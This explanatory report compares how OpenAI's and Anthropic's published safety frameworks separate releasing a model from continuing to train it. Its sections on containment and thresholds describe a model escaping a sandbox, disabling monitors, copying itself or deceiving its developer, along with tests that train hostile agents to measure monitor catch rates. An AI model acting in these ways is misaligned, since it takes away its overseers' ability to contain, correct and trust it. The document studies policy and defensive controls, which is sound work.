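# Releasing a Model and Training the Next One: How AI Developers' Safety Frameworks Separate the Two Decisions

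## Serving a model and continuing to train: two decisions after one test

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Many publish a safety framework, a policy on what the company will do as its models gain dangerous capabilities, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems without human guidance. Some frameworks set one condition for releasing such a model, which means letting people outside the company use it, and a different condition for training it further. Under these frameworks, a company can be allowed to keep training a model that is too dangerous to release.

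### Frameworks, thresholds and the test

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed these safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first version of its own that September. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR's survey of the frameworks, covers the twelve companies that had published one by December 2025.

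Most of the twelve rely on capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that calls for set safeguards or a halt once a model reaches it. Developers choose the level by describing how a disaster could happen and asking what a model would have to be able to do for it to happen. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model reaches one of the framework's biological thresholds if it gives a novice meaningfully more help in making a known biological or chemical threat than the tools of 2021 did. OpenAI has two levels of threshold, one that governs release and a higher one that also governs development.

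The test for a threshold measures the most that a determined attacker could get the model to do. OpenAI therefore tests a version that hardly ever refuses, gives it the best supporting software available and runs it at its highest settings. The company treats the result as a lower bound, because people keep finding ways to get more out of a model after testing ends. The test does not cover who will use the model, what filters will be in place or which network it will run on. Those conditions differ between a product and a training run, so a single result can lead to separate decisions about serving the model and continuing to train it.

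### One model from pretraining to general release

The developer of a hypothetical model starts with pretraining, in which software adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, until it predicts well what comes next in an enormous body of text and other data. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, such as repairing a program or finding a fact, and the software strengthens whatever led to success. Throughout training, the developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, and tests some of them. If the results are good enough, employees start to use the model in their own work. The developer may then release it to selected users before releasing it generally. In practice these steps overlap, and employees can be using one checkpoint while training continues from the same weights.

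OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides this sequence into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review to move from one stage to the next, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). As part of the scheme, OpenAI reserves some of its strongest abilities in cybersecurity and the life sciences for vetted defenders and researchers, under the names Daybreak and Rosalind.

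A dangerous capability can come to light at any of these points. A checkpoint may perform unexpectedly well halfway through training, or a model may do something during reinforcement learning that no test was designed to detect. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) records that the company concluded on 7 August 2026 that Astra, then still an upcoming model, might have crossed the higher threshold in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the finding on 1 September. Employees may also discover a capability while using a model at work, and customers may discover one after release, when the developer can withhold the model only by withdrawing it. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, if the company could not reduce the risk by quicker means, it would replace the model with a weaker one.

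The timing matters because outside scrutiny has mostly come late. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the research centre GovAI, points out that third-party evaluators have usually tested models before deployment and through external interfaces, although the risk also depends on how developers use and govern their models internally. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes risks that now emerge earlier, during development. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's long-term aim is a safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough for a stated use.

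### Three kinds of protection

Release safeguards protect against users who want to do harm. The October 2024 plans on Anthropic's (2026) policy page have four layers. Access controls fit the protections to the customer. Classifiers, which are smaller models trained to spot dangerous material, score each request, and each answer as the model writes it. Slower, more thorough monitoring backs up the classifiers, and a response team patches jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model past its refusals. These layers sit between the user and the model, so they work only while the developer runs the model.

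Someone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's filters and monitoring, and can train away its refusals. To guard against theft, Anthropic's plans included requiring more than one person to approve access to the weights, granting temporary rather than standing permissions, planting fake weights as bait and searching its offices for listening devices. Such controls are needed once the weights are worth stealing, which may be months before release, because withholding a model from the market does not stop a thief who is already inside the network.

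Development safeguards contain and monitor a model while the company trains it, tests it and uses it internally. They mainly guard against misalignment, a model's pursuit of aims or actions its developer did not intend or authorise. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm at the research stage. The company therefore trains frontier models without internet access, behind three layers: a sandbox that limits what the model can touch, a virtual machine around the workload, and a barrier between the whole computing cluster and the internet. It monitors everything the models produce there, and a central system can stop their output within 35 seconds of an order. In August 2026 OpenAI said its new monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as running the monitored models.

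OpenAI gives three reasons why a model in a laboratory needs more containment than one on sale to millions. The research model has not finished its safety training or its reviews. Researchers sometimes run it at a scale that no customer gets, as when the company set ten thousand agents to work on a single mathematical problem. And training involves a huge number of actions that nobody looks at one by one.

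Some protections matter at more than one stage. OpenAI also runs its classifiers against cyberattacks and biological weapons on internal use, and a released model can be misaligned. Still, withholding a product with weak filters removes most of the danger the filters were meant to control, while it does not reduce the danger from poorly guarded weights or a training environment that leaks. METR's survey gives much the same reason for conditions on development: continuing to train is hazardous when a model is gaining dangerous abilities and its weights are easy to steal, and some problems, such as a model that deceives its developer, may be possible to detect and correct only during training.

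### Four possible responses

When a model crosses a threshold, then, the developer can combine the two decisions in four ways.

- Release the model and keep training: a developer finds that its model could help a novice make a known pathogen, adds filters that reliably block such help, puts the model on sale and starts on the next one.
- Release the model but stop training: the filters on the product hold up well, but engineers discover a way out of the research network and halt all training runs until they have closed it.
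- Withhold the model but keep training: users could too easily talk the model out of its refusals, so it stays inside the company while researchers train it to refuse more reliably.
- Stop both: the model can plan and carry out attacks on power grids by itself, and the company has neither filters nor containment that it trusts.

In practice, responses are often partial. In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned run stayed on hold after that, while smaller training runs continued. These measures affected research, and the company announced no withdrawal of products already on sale. This was close to the second response, except that only some training stopped.

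Developers' published rules combine the two decisions differently. Meta has a level marked "do not release" and a higher one marked "stop development", so a model between the two is kept inside the company, but training may continue. G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, must restrict deployment if it lacks adequate deployment measures, and pause further development of capabilities if it lacks adequate security. Microsoft has committed to pausing both development and deployment when it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate. Amazon promises only to hold back deployment until it has found appropriate safeguards.

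*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six of the twelve companies as having conditions for halting both deployment and development at the end of 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Naver, Amazon and xAI had them for deployment only, Magic and NVIDIA for development only, and Cohere for neither. The count does not reflect how demanding the conditions are. A company can also have conditions for both without separating the two decisions, as Microsoft does by applying a single rule to both.

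### What counts as deployment, and as further training

The four responses assume that a model is either on the market or in training, which leaves out internal use. A company can let its staff and systems use a model without selling it or changing its weights, and some of the model's work may be research on its successor. "Withhold but keep training" therefore covers both a model kept in a sealed test environment and one that writes the company's code all day.

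Developers use the word "deployment" for both internal use and release, often adding an adjective to show which they mean but sometimes not. OpenAI extends its framework to some agents "deployed only internally". Its November 2026 document treats the start of internal use as a large change in risk, because the model leaves the research sandbox and gains access to the internet, the staff's Slack messages, the source code and the company's infrastructure. Containment can do less there, so the company depends more on alignment tests and monitoring. A pause can also cover internal use. In October 2026, KSL reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that OpenAI had resumed both reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models. California's Senate Bill 53 mentions extensive internal use alongside the decision to deploy. A promise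 not to "deploy" a dangerous model is much weaker if it doesn't cover internal use, so a reader has to check what the word means each time.

"Further training" has a similar problem. It can mean more training of the same model or the training of a more capable successor. OpenAI commits to "halt further development" at its higher threshold until it has specified adequate safeguards, which could cover only that model or all later ones too. On the narrow reading, a company could stop work on the model that crossed the threshold and immediately begin a stronger one. Anthropic's 2025 policy ruled this out when a model needed a higher standard of security that the company could not yet provide. In that case, Anthropic would not train any model of comparable or greater capability. To keep that commitment, it had to measure new models during pretraining and compare them with the old one.

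Both readings have drawbacks. annawang (2026) proposes compulsory waiting periods in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* and separates three things that a wait could block: external deployment, internal deployment and the training of future checkpoints. Her proposal would block internal use beyond safety testing but let a developer keep training a checkpoint's weights. She argues that blocking the next checkpoint too would encourage developers to submit fewer checkpoints for testing. She adds that better training methods would pile up unused, so progress might come in a larger jump once training resumed.

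### Risk or convenience

Developers have a good reason to be stricter about release than about further training, because a model that outsiders cannot reach cannot help them build a weapon. But separating the two decisions may also let a company keep what it values most. A developer that delays release while still using the model internally and training the next one gives up some months of sales, which are the easiest part to recover.

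A rule can protect the public and serve the company that follows it. A car maker that keeps a faulty prototype off public roads but keeps driving it on a private track protects other drivers and the development of its next model. Whether the rule is good depends mostly on the fence around the track. The company's interest does not weaken the fence, but it is a reason for someone else to inspect it.

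## OpenAI: one threshold for release, a higher one for further development

OpenAI has set separate conditions for release and for further training since it first published a safety framework. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set a ceiling on the risk of any model the company released and a higher ceiling for any model it continued to develop. In April 2025 OpenAI replaced the ceilings with two thresholds, High and Critical, which it later used to judge Astra. Both versions let the company keep training some models that it may not release, but they differ in how easily anyone could check whether the company had followed its rules.

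### Four levels and two scores

The 2023 version covered four categories of risk: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy, including the ability to copy itself, gather resources and carry out AI research. OpenAI graded each category as low, medium, high or critical. Under its cybersecurity definitions, a low-risk model gives attackers little beyond translation and help with sorting through documents. A medium-risk model might double the speed at which a skilled hacker works. A high-risk model can, without human help, find a valuable flaw in well-defended software and work out how to exploit it. A critical-risk model can do the same for flaws of every severity in all software, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a goal.

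OpenAI planned to score each model twice in every category. For the pre-mitigation score, testers would look for the worst the model could do, using tailored prompts and versions fine-tuned for the misuse being tested. For the post-mitigation score, they would repeat the tests with the model's safeguards in place. In the sample scorecard, a hypothetical model could buy server space if it had enough supporting software, but it failed with its safeguards on, and its autonomy score fell from medium to low.

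Three rules followed from the scores:

- If the pre-mitigation score reached high in any category, OpenAI had to harden its security against theft of the weights.
- If the post-mitigation score was above medium, OpenAI could not release the model.
- If the post-mitigation score was above high, OpenAI could not develop the model further.

OpenAI could therefore continue training a model that still scored high after mitigation, but could not release it. This version of the framework defined deployment as release for external impact, so neither threshold dealt specifically with internal use.

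The ceiling on development had an exception for "safety-enhancing development". OpenAI could keep making a dangerous model safer, but it could make the model more capable only if it could "reasonably assure" itself that this was safe. The exception makes sense because teaching a model to refuse harmful requests takes training, so a complete stop would leave the model as dangerous as it was when tested. But the same training can make a model both safer and more capable. A model that learns to follow instructions more exactly is safer in some respects and more useful to an attacker in others, and OpenAI offered no way to decide which kind of training a given run was.

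A post-mitigation score is also better for judging a product than a training run, because refusals and filters do little to prevent theft of the model or misbehaviour by the model itself. OpenAI addressed such misbehaviour in a single sentence, which required dependable evidence that a model with critical abilities would not start critical-level tasks unless someone explicitly told it to.

### A halt set off by a forecast

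OpenAI ended the 2023 version with two hypothetical cases. The second shows how the higher threshold would work, from the first warning until development resumes. The Preparedness team, which runs the tests, discovers a much more effective way of prompting the company's models. Although no model has changed, the team now forecasts that the next one will reach the critical level in cybersecurity within six months, once training finishes. The team asks for an urgent review. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel with members from across the company, accepts the evidence, and so does the chief executive.

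OpenAI then stops training the model until it has mitigations that will keep the post-mitigation score at "high" or below. It also strengthens its security, because more people would now want to steal the weights. The advisory group consults the relevant teams and proposes mitigations, the chief executive approves them, and the board does not overrule the decision. The Preparedness team tests the model every month, with and without the mitigations, until it finds that they are good enough. If OpenAI can find a qualified outside auditor, the auditor confirms the result. The company begins the training that would take the model to "critical" only after these steps.

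In OpenAI's example, the halt comes before the danger exists, which is when a halt is most useful. If OpenAI waited for a finished model to fail the test, the weights would already be worth stealing and the containment might already be too weak. But an early halt makes the mitigations harder to check. The team can test them only on the weaker model it has, so the auditor is confirming a prediction about how they will hold up on a stronger one. OpenAI did not explain how to make that prediction. The halt in its example also applies only to "that model", and OpenAI did not specify whether the computers could be used for a different one in the meantime.

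A model with a post-mitigation score of high would meet OpenAI's condition for further development but not its condition for release. To release it, OpenAI would have to lower the score to medium, perhaps by offering the model only to trusted customers, which the 2023 version of its framework counted as a possible mitigation.

### Version 2: two thresholds in three categories

In the 2025 version, OpenAI said that its models had been too weak to cause severe harm even without safeguards, but that this was about to change. It also wanted automated tests that could keep pace with more frequent releases, and slower expert studies to check those tests. The company dropped the low and medium levels because it had not used them in running the framework.

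OpenAI's announcement *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) distinguishes the two remaining capability levels by the kind of danger. A model with High capability could increase the risk from existing routes to severe harm, while one with Critical capability could open unprecedented routes. The thresholds apply to three tracked categories.

| Category | High | Critical | Required at High |
|---|---|---|---|
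| Biological and chemical | Gives novices meaningful help in making a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, when connected to laboratory equipment, makes a biological threat from start to finish without human help | Security controls; safeguards against misuse before release |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new attack strategies from a stated goal | Security controls; safeguards against misuse before release; safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use |
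| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research: either a superhuman research agent, or a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Security controls |

The High threshold mainly governs release, but its security controls also apply during development. These controls include strict limits on who can access the model's weights, approval by more than one person for changes to critical infrastructure, staff on call around the clock and regular outside audits. At the Critical threshold, OpenAI must also have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

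Version 2 of the framework changed which dangers can stop development. It lowered the cybersecurity threshold slightly, from flaws in all software to flaws in many well-defended critical systems, and removed grounds for a halt in other areas. Under the 2023 version, a model was critical if it could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests, or if it could survive and copy itself in the wild. Version 2 leaves persuasion to OpenAI's usage policies and rules for model behaviour, because the company holds that the harm does not meet the framework's definition of severe. It moved self-replication to a list of Research Categories, which OpenAI studies but has set no thresholds for, because the company thought its account of the threat was too immature. Neither ability would by itself trigger a halt under version 2. If a model proved able to replicate itself, OpenAI planned to make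 replication a tracked category.

### Where High already reaches inside the company

In version 2, the High threshold broadly restricts release and the Critical threshold restricts development. In cybersecurity, however, a model with High capability also needs safeguards against misalignment before OpenAI uses it internally on a large scale.

OpenAI's reason is that such a model threatens the tools the company uses to control models. Sandboxes and monitoring systems are software, and a model that can break into well-defended software might be able to break out of a sandbox or disable a monitor. If it can also work for long periods without direction, OpenAI could lose its ability to track every other risk. This could happen even without a release, while the model is working for OpenAI's own engineers.

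To meet the requirement, OpenAI must show that it has dealt with every plausible known way the model could cause severe harm by itself. It can argue that the model lacks the ability to act alone, that the model has good values, that it reliably follows instructions, that people and other AI systems would catch it in time, or that its environment prevents it from doing damage. Version 2 suggests ways to check some of these arguments. Testers can train an agent to be as hostile as possible and see how often the monitors catch it. They can also test the model against a deliberately weakened copy of the security controls. If the model can't get past that copy, OpenAI has some reason to trust the actual controls.

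The scope of the requirement is less certain. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, lists these safeguards among the consequences of High cyber capability but adds the word "probably". OpenAI did not define "large-scale", and it described the danger as arising together with long-range autonomy, so it could argue that the rule does not cover a modest internal trial or a model that soon loses track of its task. The rule also covers internal use but not training, so under version 2 a High cyber model in the middle of reinforcement learning needs the security controls but does not need the misalignment safeguards until OpenAI starts using it.

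### The halt clause

For Critical capability, OpenAI commits to "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard". The wording is almost the same in all three categories. Under this wording, OpenAI could resume development once it has specified the safeguards, even if it hasn't implemented them. This is a much lighter duty than in 2023, when the mitigations had to be in place.

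The halt clause is more sensibly read together with version 2's separate requirement that a Critical model have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development. On that reading, OpenAI stops training until it has a standard for safeguards, and afterwards trains only with safeguards that are good enough. Read alone, the clause would let OpenAI resume training as soon as it had written the standard. OpenAI never spells out what happens if the standard exists but the safeguards do not yet meet it. Continuing to train would then break the separate requirement but not the halt clause, so someone who wanted to restart early could cite the clause. OpenAI also put the clause in a column headed "guidelines", a weaker word than the "commit" it used for the 2023 ceiling.

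The new clause is stricter in one respect because it has no exception for safety-enhancing development, so a literal halt would also stop the training that makes the model safer. OpenAI seems unlikely to have intended this. Such a halt would give even cautious employees a reason to lift it quickly, or to treat safety training as something other than development.

Version 2 also gives forecasts less weight. In 2023, a forecast of critical capability was enough to require mitigations in advance, and in the framework's example, OpenAI halted development. Version 2 still requires extra safeguards for a model that OpenAI expects to reach Critical, but it requires a halt only when a model reaches that threshold. The testing schedule is looser too. The 2023 plan was to test before, during and after training, including whenever the effective computing power behind a model more than doubled. Under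 version 2, OpenAI tests a checkpoint during development if its forecasts and threat models justify it.

### Section 4.4: a standard still to be written

The halt clause refers to a Critical standard that version 2 does not contain. The examples in its appendix describe safeguards for High capability only. In section 4.4, OpenAI stated that it had no Critical models and that it expected to "further update this Preparedness Framework" before any model reached that level.

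One can defend leaving the standard blank. In April 2025 nobody knew what a Critical model would look like or which safeguards would work on it, and a detailed standard might have been obsolete by the time OpenAI needed it. If the update came late, the halt clause would make up for the missing standard by keeping training stopped until OpenAI had written one.

This arrangement is weak because OpenAI may set the standard when it already has a model waiting. It would then know which safeguards it could build within a few weeks and what it would lose with each further week. Section 4.4 expresses only an expectation, and the general commitment to review the framework at least once a year does not oblige the company to fill this gap. In May, when it introduced a separate document on compliance with Californian and European law, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still "the foundation"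 of its approach. In August, when Astra was possibly at Critical, OpenAI was still writing about changes to the framework in the future tense.

### If a rival releases without safeguards

Version 2 also lets OpenAI adjust the safeguards it requires in an area if a rival develops or releases a system with High or Critical capability in that area without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the rival.

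The clause is based on marginal risk, the danger that one more model adds to what already exists. Suppose a rival sells a model that will help anyone make a known pathogen. A terrorist blocked by OpenAI's filters can use the rival's model instead, so the filters prevent less harm but still get in the way of honest biologists. It could make sense to relax them somewhat, but OpenAI must stay more protective than the rival, which limits how far it can go. Two companies that both followed such a rule could not keep undercutting each other, although a single careless competitor could lead both to weaken their safeguards until they were just above its own.

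The argument is much weaker for development. A rival's careless release does not make OpenAI's training environment harder to escape from, and a model that escapes from OpenAI adds to the danger whatever else is on the market. However, the clause covers Critical as well as High capability and is not limited to release safeguards, so it appears to extend to the conditions on development. The requirement not to increase overall risk should rule out most uses of the clause for development, but whether it does depends on OpenAI, which makes that assessment under version 2.

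Rivals' conduct can also affect decisions without this clause. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient for a deployment, it considers, among other things, the baseline risk from other companies' models. OpenAI's framework does not require the company to acknowledge this factor publicly. Outsiders would know about a formal adjustment, but they might not know if the risk from rivals' models had led the group to judge the safeguards sufficient in the first place.

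### Who decides

The Safety Advisory Group reads two reports on each model that the framework covers. The Capabilities Report gives the test results, and the Safeguards Report lists the ways severe harm could happen, the safeguards against each, and the remaining risk. The group then makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership (the chief executive or someone the chief executive names), which makes the final decision, "including accepting any residual risks". The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

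The group advises OpenAI's leadership but cannot block its decisions. Leadership appoints the group's members and chair to one-year terms and may decide without consulting the group. In both versions, OpenAI writes that the group has no power to "filibuster" and asks it to prefer measures that disrupt the company's work as little as possible. The 2023 version described a pause in deployment or development as a last resort. The board is therefore the strongest check on the chief executive, but it has to intervene after a decision has been made.

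This procedure fits release better than further training. The group can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence about the safeguards, or propose stronger safeguards or different deployment conditions. Version 2 has no similar list of options for a training halt and does not specify what evidence would be enough to end one. Presumably leadership would decide on the group's advice, as it does in other cases.

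Outside checks are more conditional in version 2. In 2023 OpenAI committed to having independent third parties audit its scores, at intervals set by the advisory group or at the request of leadership or the board. Under version 2 it brings in outside testers if it thinks a deployment warrants them and suitable ones are available. The 2023 text also required the Preparedness team to report monthly to the advisory group, leadership and the board, whereas version 2 doesn't assign the technical work to a team by that name. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July 2026, which the company disputes.

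### From a ceiling to a judgement

The largest change between the versions is in how OpenAI decides whether a dangerous model has become safe enough. Under the 2023 version, it would repeat the capability tests on the safeguarded model and compare the score with a fixed ceiling. Under the 2025 version, it asks whether the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. OpenAI called the old method "flawed", with some justification. A model that refuses every test question looks harmless until somebody finds a jailbreak that makes it answer. The tests also barely measure safeguards such as checking customers' identities, banning abusive accounts and patching jailbreaks within hours, which may prevent attacks without changing the model's answers to the test questions.

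The newer method assesses each safeguard separately. OpenAI identifies a way the harm could happen, chooses a safeguard against it, decides how to measure whether the safeguard works, and sets the result the safeguard must achieve. The measure for a filter might be how much effort a skilled attacker needs to get past it, and for a monitor, the share of harmful actions it catches. This is a better way to find out whether a system is safe, and it lets OpenAI add new kinds of safeguard without revising the framework.

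The drawback is that OpenAI now sets the standard for release case by case. Version 2 does not state how small a risk must be to count as sufficiently minimised, or how confident the company must be. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomes the clearer structure and the attention to misalignment during internal use, but objects that the sections on safeguards set no level of assurance, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment". Under the 2023 rules, OpenAI could not sell a model with a published post-mitigation score of high, so anyone could have spotted a breach by comparing the scorecard with the products on sale. Outsiders cannot make the same check under version 2, because a decision to release is itself a finding that the safeguards are sufficient.

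The old ceilings were not very firm. OpenAI called its own levels speculative, left the details of the tests for later, and filled the sample scorecard with placeholders instead of percentages. It also scored its own models, so if it wanted a medium, it could have looked for a test that gave one. But the ceilings did provide a scale fixed in advance. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz regrets the loss of the low and medium levels for a similar reason, since they had helped people think about degrees of danger even when they triggered no action.

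OpenAI also changed how the two decisions differ. In 2023 it accepted up to high remaining risk in a model under development, but only up to medium in a released one. In 2025 it applied the same standard, "sufficiently minimize", to both decisions, but set a higher capability threshold for applying it to development than to release. Before release, a Critical model now needs safeguards that OpenAI finds sufficient, rather than a reduction of two risk levels. OpenAI cleared Astra on this basis in September 2026.

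The loss of a fixed standard matters more for development than for release. Outsiders can attack a released model's filters and publish what they find, whatever OpenAI has concluded about the filters, but they cannot attack the training environment unless the company gives them access.

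## Anthropic: from a rule to pause both to case-by-case judgement

Until February 2026, Anthropic had a firmer rule on further training than OpenAI did. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, a single capability threshold could delay both release and training, although the two decisions depended on different safeguards. Anthropic has since dropped its general commitment to pause. It now publishes its assessment of the risks and decides case by case whether to pause.

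### The 2023 policy

In the first version of the policy, Anthropic (2023) divided the dangers of a powerful model into two classes. Deployment risks come from customers or employees using the model. Containment risks come from merely possessing it, since someone could steal the weights or the model could escape during internal use. Anthropic's measures against deployment risks determined when it could deploy a model, and those against containment risks determined when it could train one.

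Anthropic graded both kinds of measure in AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle pathogens. Its best model at the time, Claude 2, needed only ASL-2 measures. A model would need ASL-3 measures if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself without human help. Refusals did not count in a model's favour, because removing them would almost certainly cost less than 1 per cent of what the model had cost to train.

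Anthropic committed to pause scaling, delay deployment, or both, whenever it could not meet the requirements for the level its models were about to reach. It defined scaling as any broad increase in capabilities, whether from more computing power or better algorithms. A pause would therefore have covered successors as well as the current model. OpenAI's halt clause leaves open whether a halt would cover successors.

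To avoid training past a threshold by accident, Anthropic planned to test a model each time its effective compute grew fourfold. Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power. The tests would give a warning once a model reached one-sixth of the dangerous level. If that level were 600 units, the warning would come at 100. A model at 99 units would not trigger the warning, but it could grow to only 396 by the next test, so Anthropic would still catch it in time. In October 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that it had not designed its tests in one area around this sixfold margin, and that its methods could not predict such margins with confidence. It dropped the sixfold figure from the second version of the policy.

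If a warning came and Anthropic lacked the containment measures for the next level, it would pause training and investigate. If the test turned out to be too cautious, Anthropic could correct it. Otherwise, it would resume training only after defining the next level and putting the containment measures in place. Customers would keep the models they already had, and Anthropic committed to managing its finances so that it could afford the pause.

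### The security standard as the condition for training

By Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the two sets of measures had become a Security Standard and a Deployment Standard. The ASL-3 Security Standard required Anthropic to make it unlikely that criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and most other attackers could steal the weights, but it did not require this for states that targeted Anthropic in particular. Anthropic expected this work to occupy 5 to 10 per cent of its staff. The ASL-3 Deployment Standard required it to show that its safeguards would withstand persistent attempts at misuse. This standard also covered employees, but for them Anthropic could rely on access controls and monitoring.

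The standards that a model needed depended on the threshold it crossed:

- A model that could significantly help someone with a basic technical education to make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon needed both ASL-3 standards.
- A model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic needed the ASL-3 Security Standard, together with a written case that the company had reduced the risks from misalignment to an acceptable level.

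In a footnote, Anthropic said it considered meeting the ASL-3 Security Standard sufficient to continue training, whether or not it had met the Deployment Standard. Releasing a model over the weapons threshold required both standards. Poor security would therefore have delayed training as well as release, while poor filters would have delayed only release.

This division matches the dangers fairly closely, but it has a gap. In 2023 Anthropic counted a model's escape during internal use as a containment risk, and so as a reason not to train, but the 2025 Security Standard mainly addressed theft. Anthropic did not make clear whether it could keep training a model able to do a junior researcher's job while the case on misalignment was still unfinished.

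Anthropic could also avoid a halt through interim measures. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, could approve measures that were quicker to build and gave the same assurance as the standard. These might include blocking some answers or having a weaker model handle one subject for release, and moving the weights to an isolated network for security. Anthropic would withdraw a model or delete its weights only if such measures failed, which it expected to be rare. The two officers had to share their plan with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of the directors, but they decided themselves whether a substitute was good enough.

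### Claude Opus 4 and the first use of ASL-3

Anthropic first activated the ASL-3 standards in May 2025, for Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer show that the model was safely below the weapons threshold. The policy required the standards in that case, even though Anthropic had not established that the model crossed the threshold. Anthropic explained that the nearer a model is to a threshold, the longer it takes to determine whether the model has crossed it. Activating the safeguards early made the release simpler and gave the company practice in running them.

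Both standards were in place at launch, so Anthropic could release the model and keep training. If the filters had been late, Anthropic would have delayed the release of Opus 4 while continuing to work on its successor. If the security had been late, it would have had to find an adequate substitute or stop training anything as capable as Opus 4.

The company had also just made the Security Standard easier to meet. Version 2.2 took effect in the same month, and its only change was to exclude all sophisticated insiders from the attackers the standard had to protect against. The previous version had excluded only the most sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that the weapons threat came from large numbers of people gaining access to an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft by one of a few employees. The argument is reasonable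 for biological weapons, but Anthropic was deciding how strict the standard should be in the same weeks that it had to meet it. OpenAI has not yet written its Critical standard and may face the same temptation.

Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reported a gap in the release safeguards. The classifiers against biological weapons had not been running for some of Anthropic's contractors. According to 吕 (2026), in *国产模型紧追，Anthropic IPO前“自曝”新模型与安全事故*, a setting intended for internal use had switched them off for about 50,000 outside contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. The same setting switched off logging, so the company's normal monitoring missed the fault for almost a year. A later review found no evidence of misuse, but the gap began in the month when Anthropic announced the safeguards, and nobody outside the company could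 have known about it for eleven months.

### Version 3.0: what Anthropic will do alone

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, explains the rewrite as a response to a collective action problem. The danger to the public depends on what all developers do. If a careful company stops while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful company can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

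The company therefore separated what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. For models that could help a novice make a known chemical or biological weapon, it promises to keep or improve its ASL-3 protections. For models that could automate AI research, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that even a leading state could not use stolen weights to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require Security Level 4 on a scale from the research organisation RAND. The old policy would have required Anthropic itself to have security against states. The company now promises instead to research better security, keep thorough records of its own AI development, and test its models' alignment.

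Two kinds of public document partly replaced the old rule. In a Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic sets itself goals, which it does not treat as hard commitments, and reports on its progress. By April it had met two of these goals by launching its more ambitious security research projects and finishing an internal report on data retention. Every three to six months it also publishes a Risk Report on its released models and on any internal models that pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. Anthropic has to state in each report whether it thinks the benefits justify the risks, and why.

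The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each Risk Report and any resulting plans for development or deployment. If Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the board and the Trust must also approve the report. An outside review is required only if a model has crossed the threshold for automated research and the public report leaves out important information. Since April 2026, the Trust can also ask for an outside review.

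### Delays that depend on competitors

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, contains two commitments to delay. Both apply only to a "highly capable" model and depend on the state of the competition.

In one case, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It will then delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the other case, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument that the model is safe. Anthropic will then delay until it has reduced the risk at least as much as they have.

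This leaves out probably the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one of them is careless. Anthropic does not commit to a delay in that case. It does promise to make a significant effort to adopt any rival's safeguard that is clearly better than its own and no more expensive, but it will not necessarily delay anything in the meantime.

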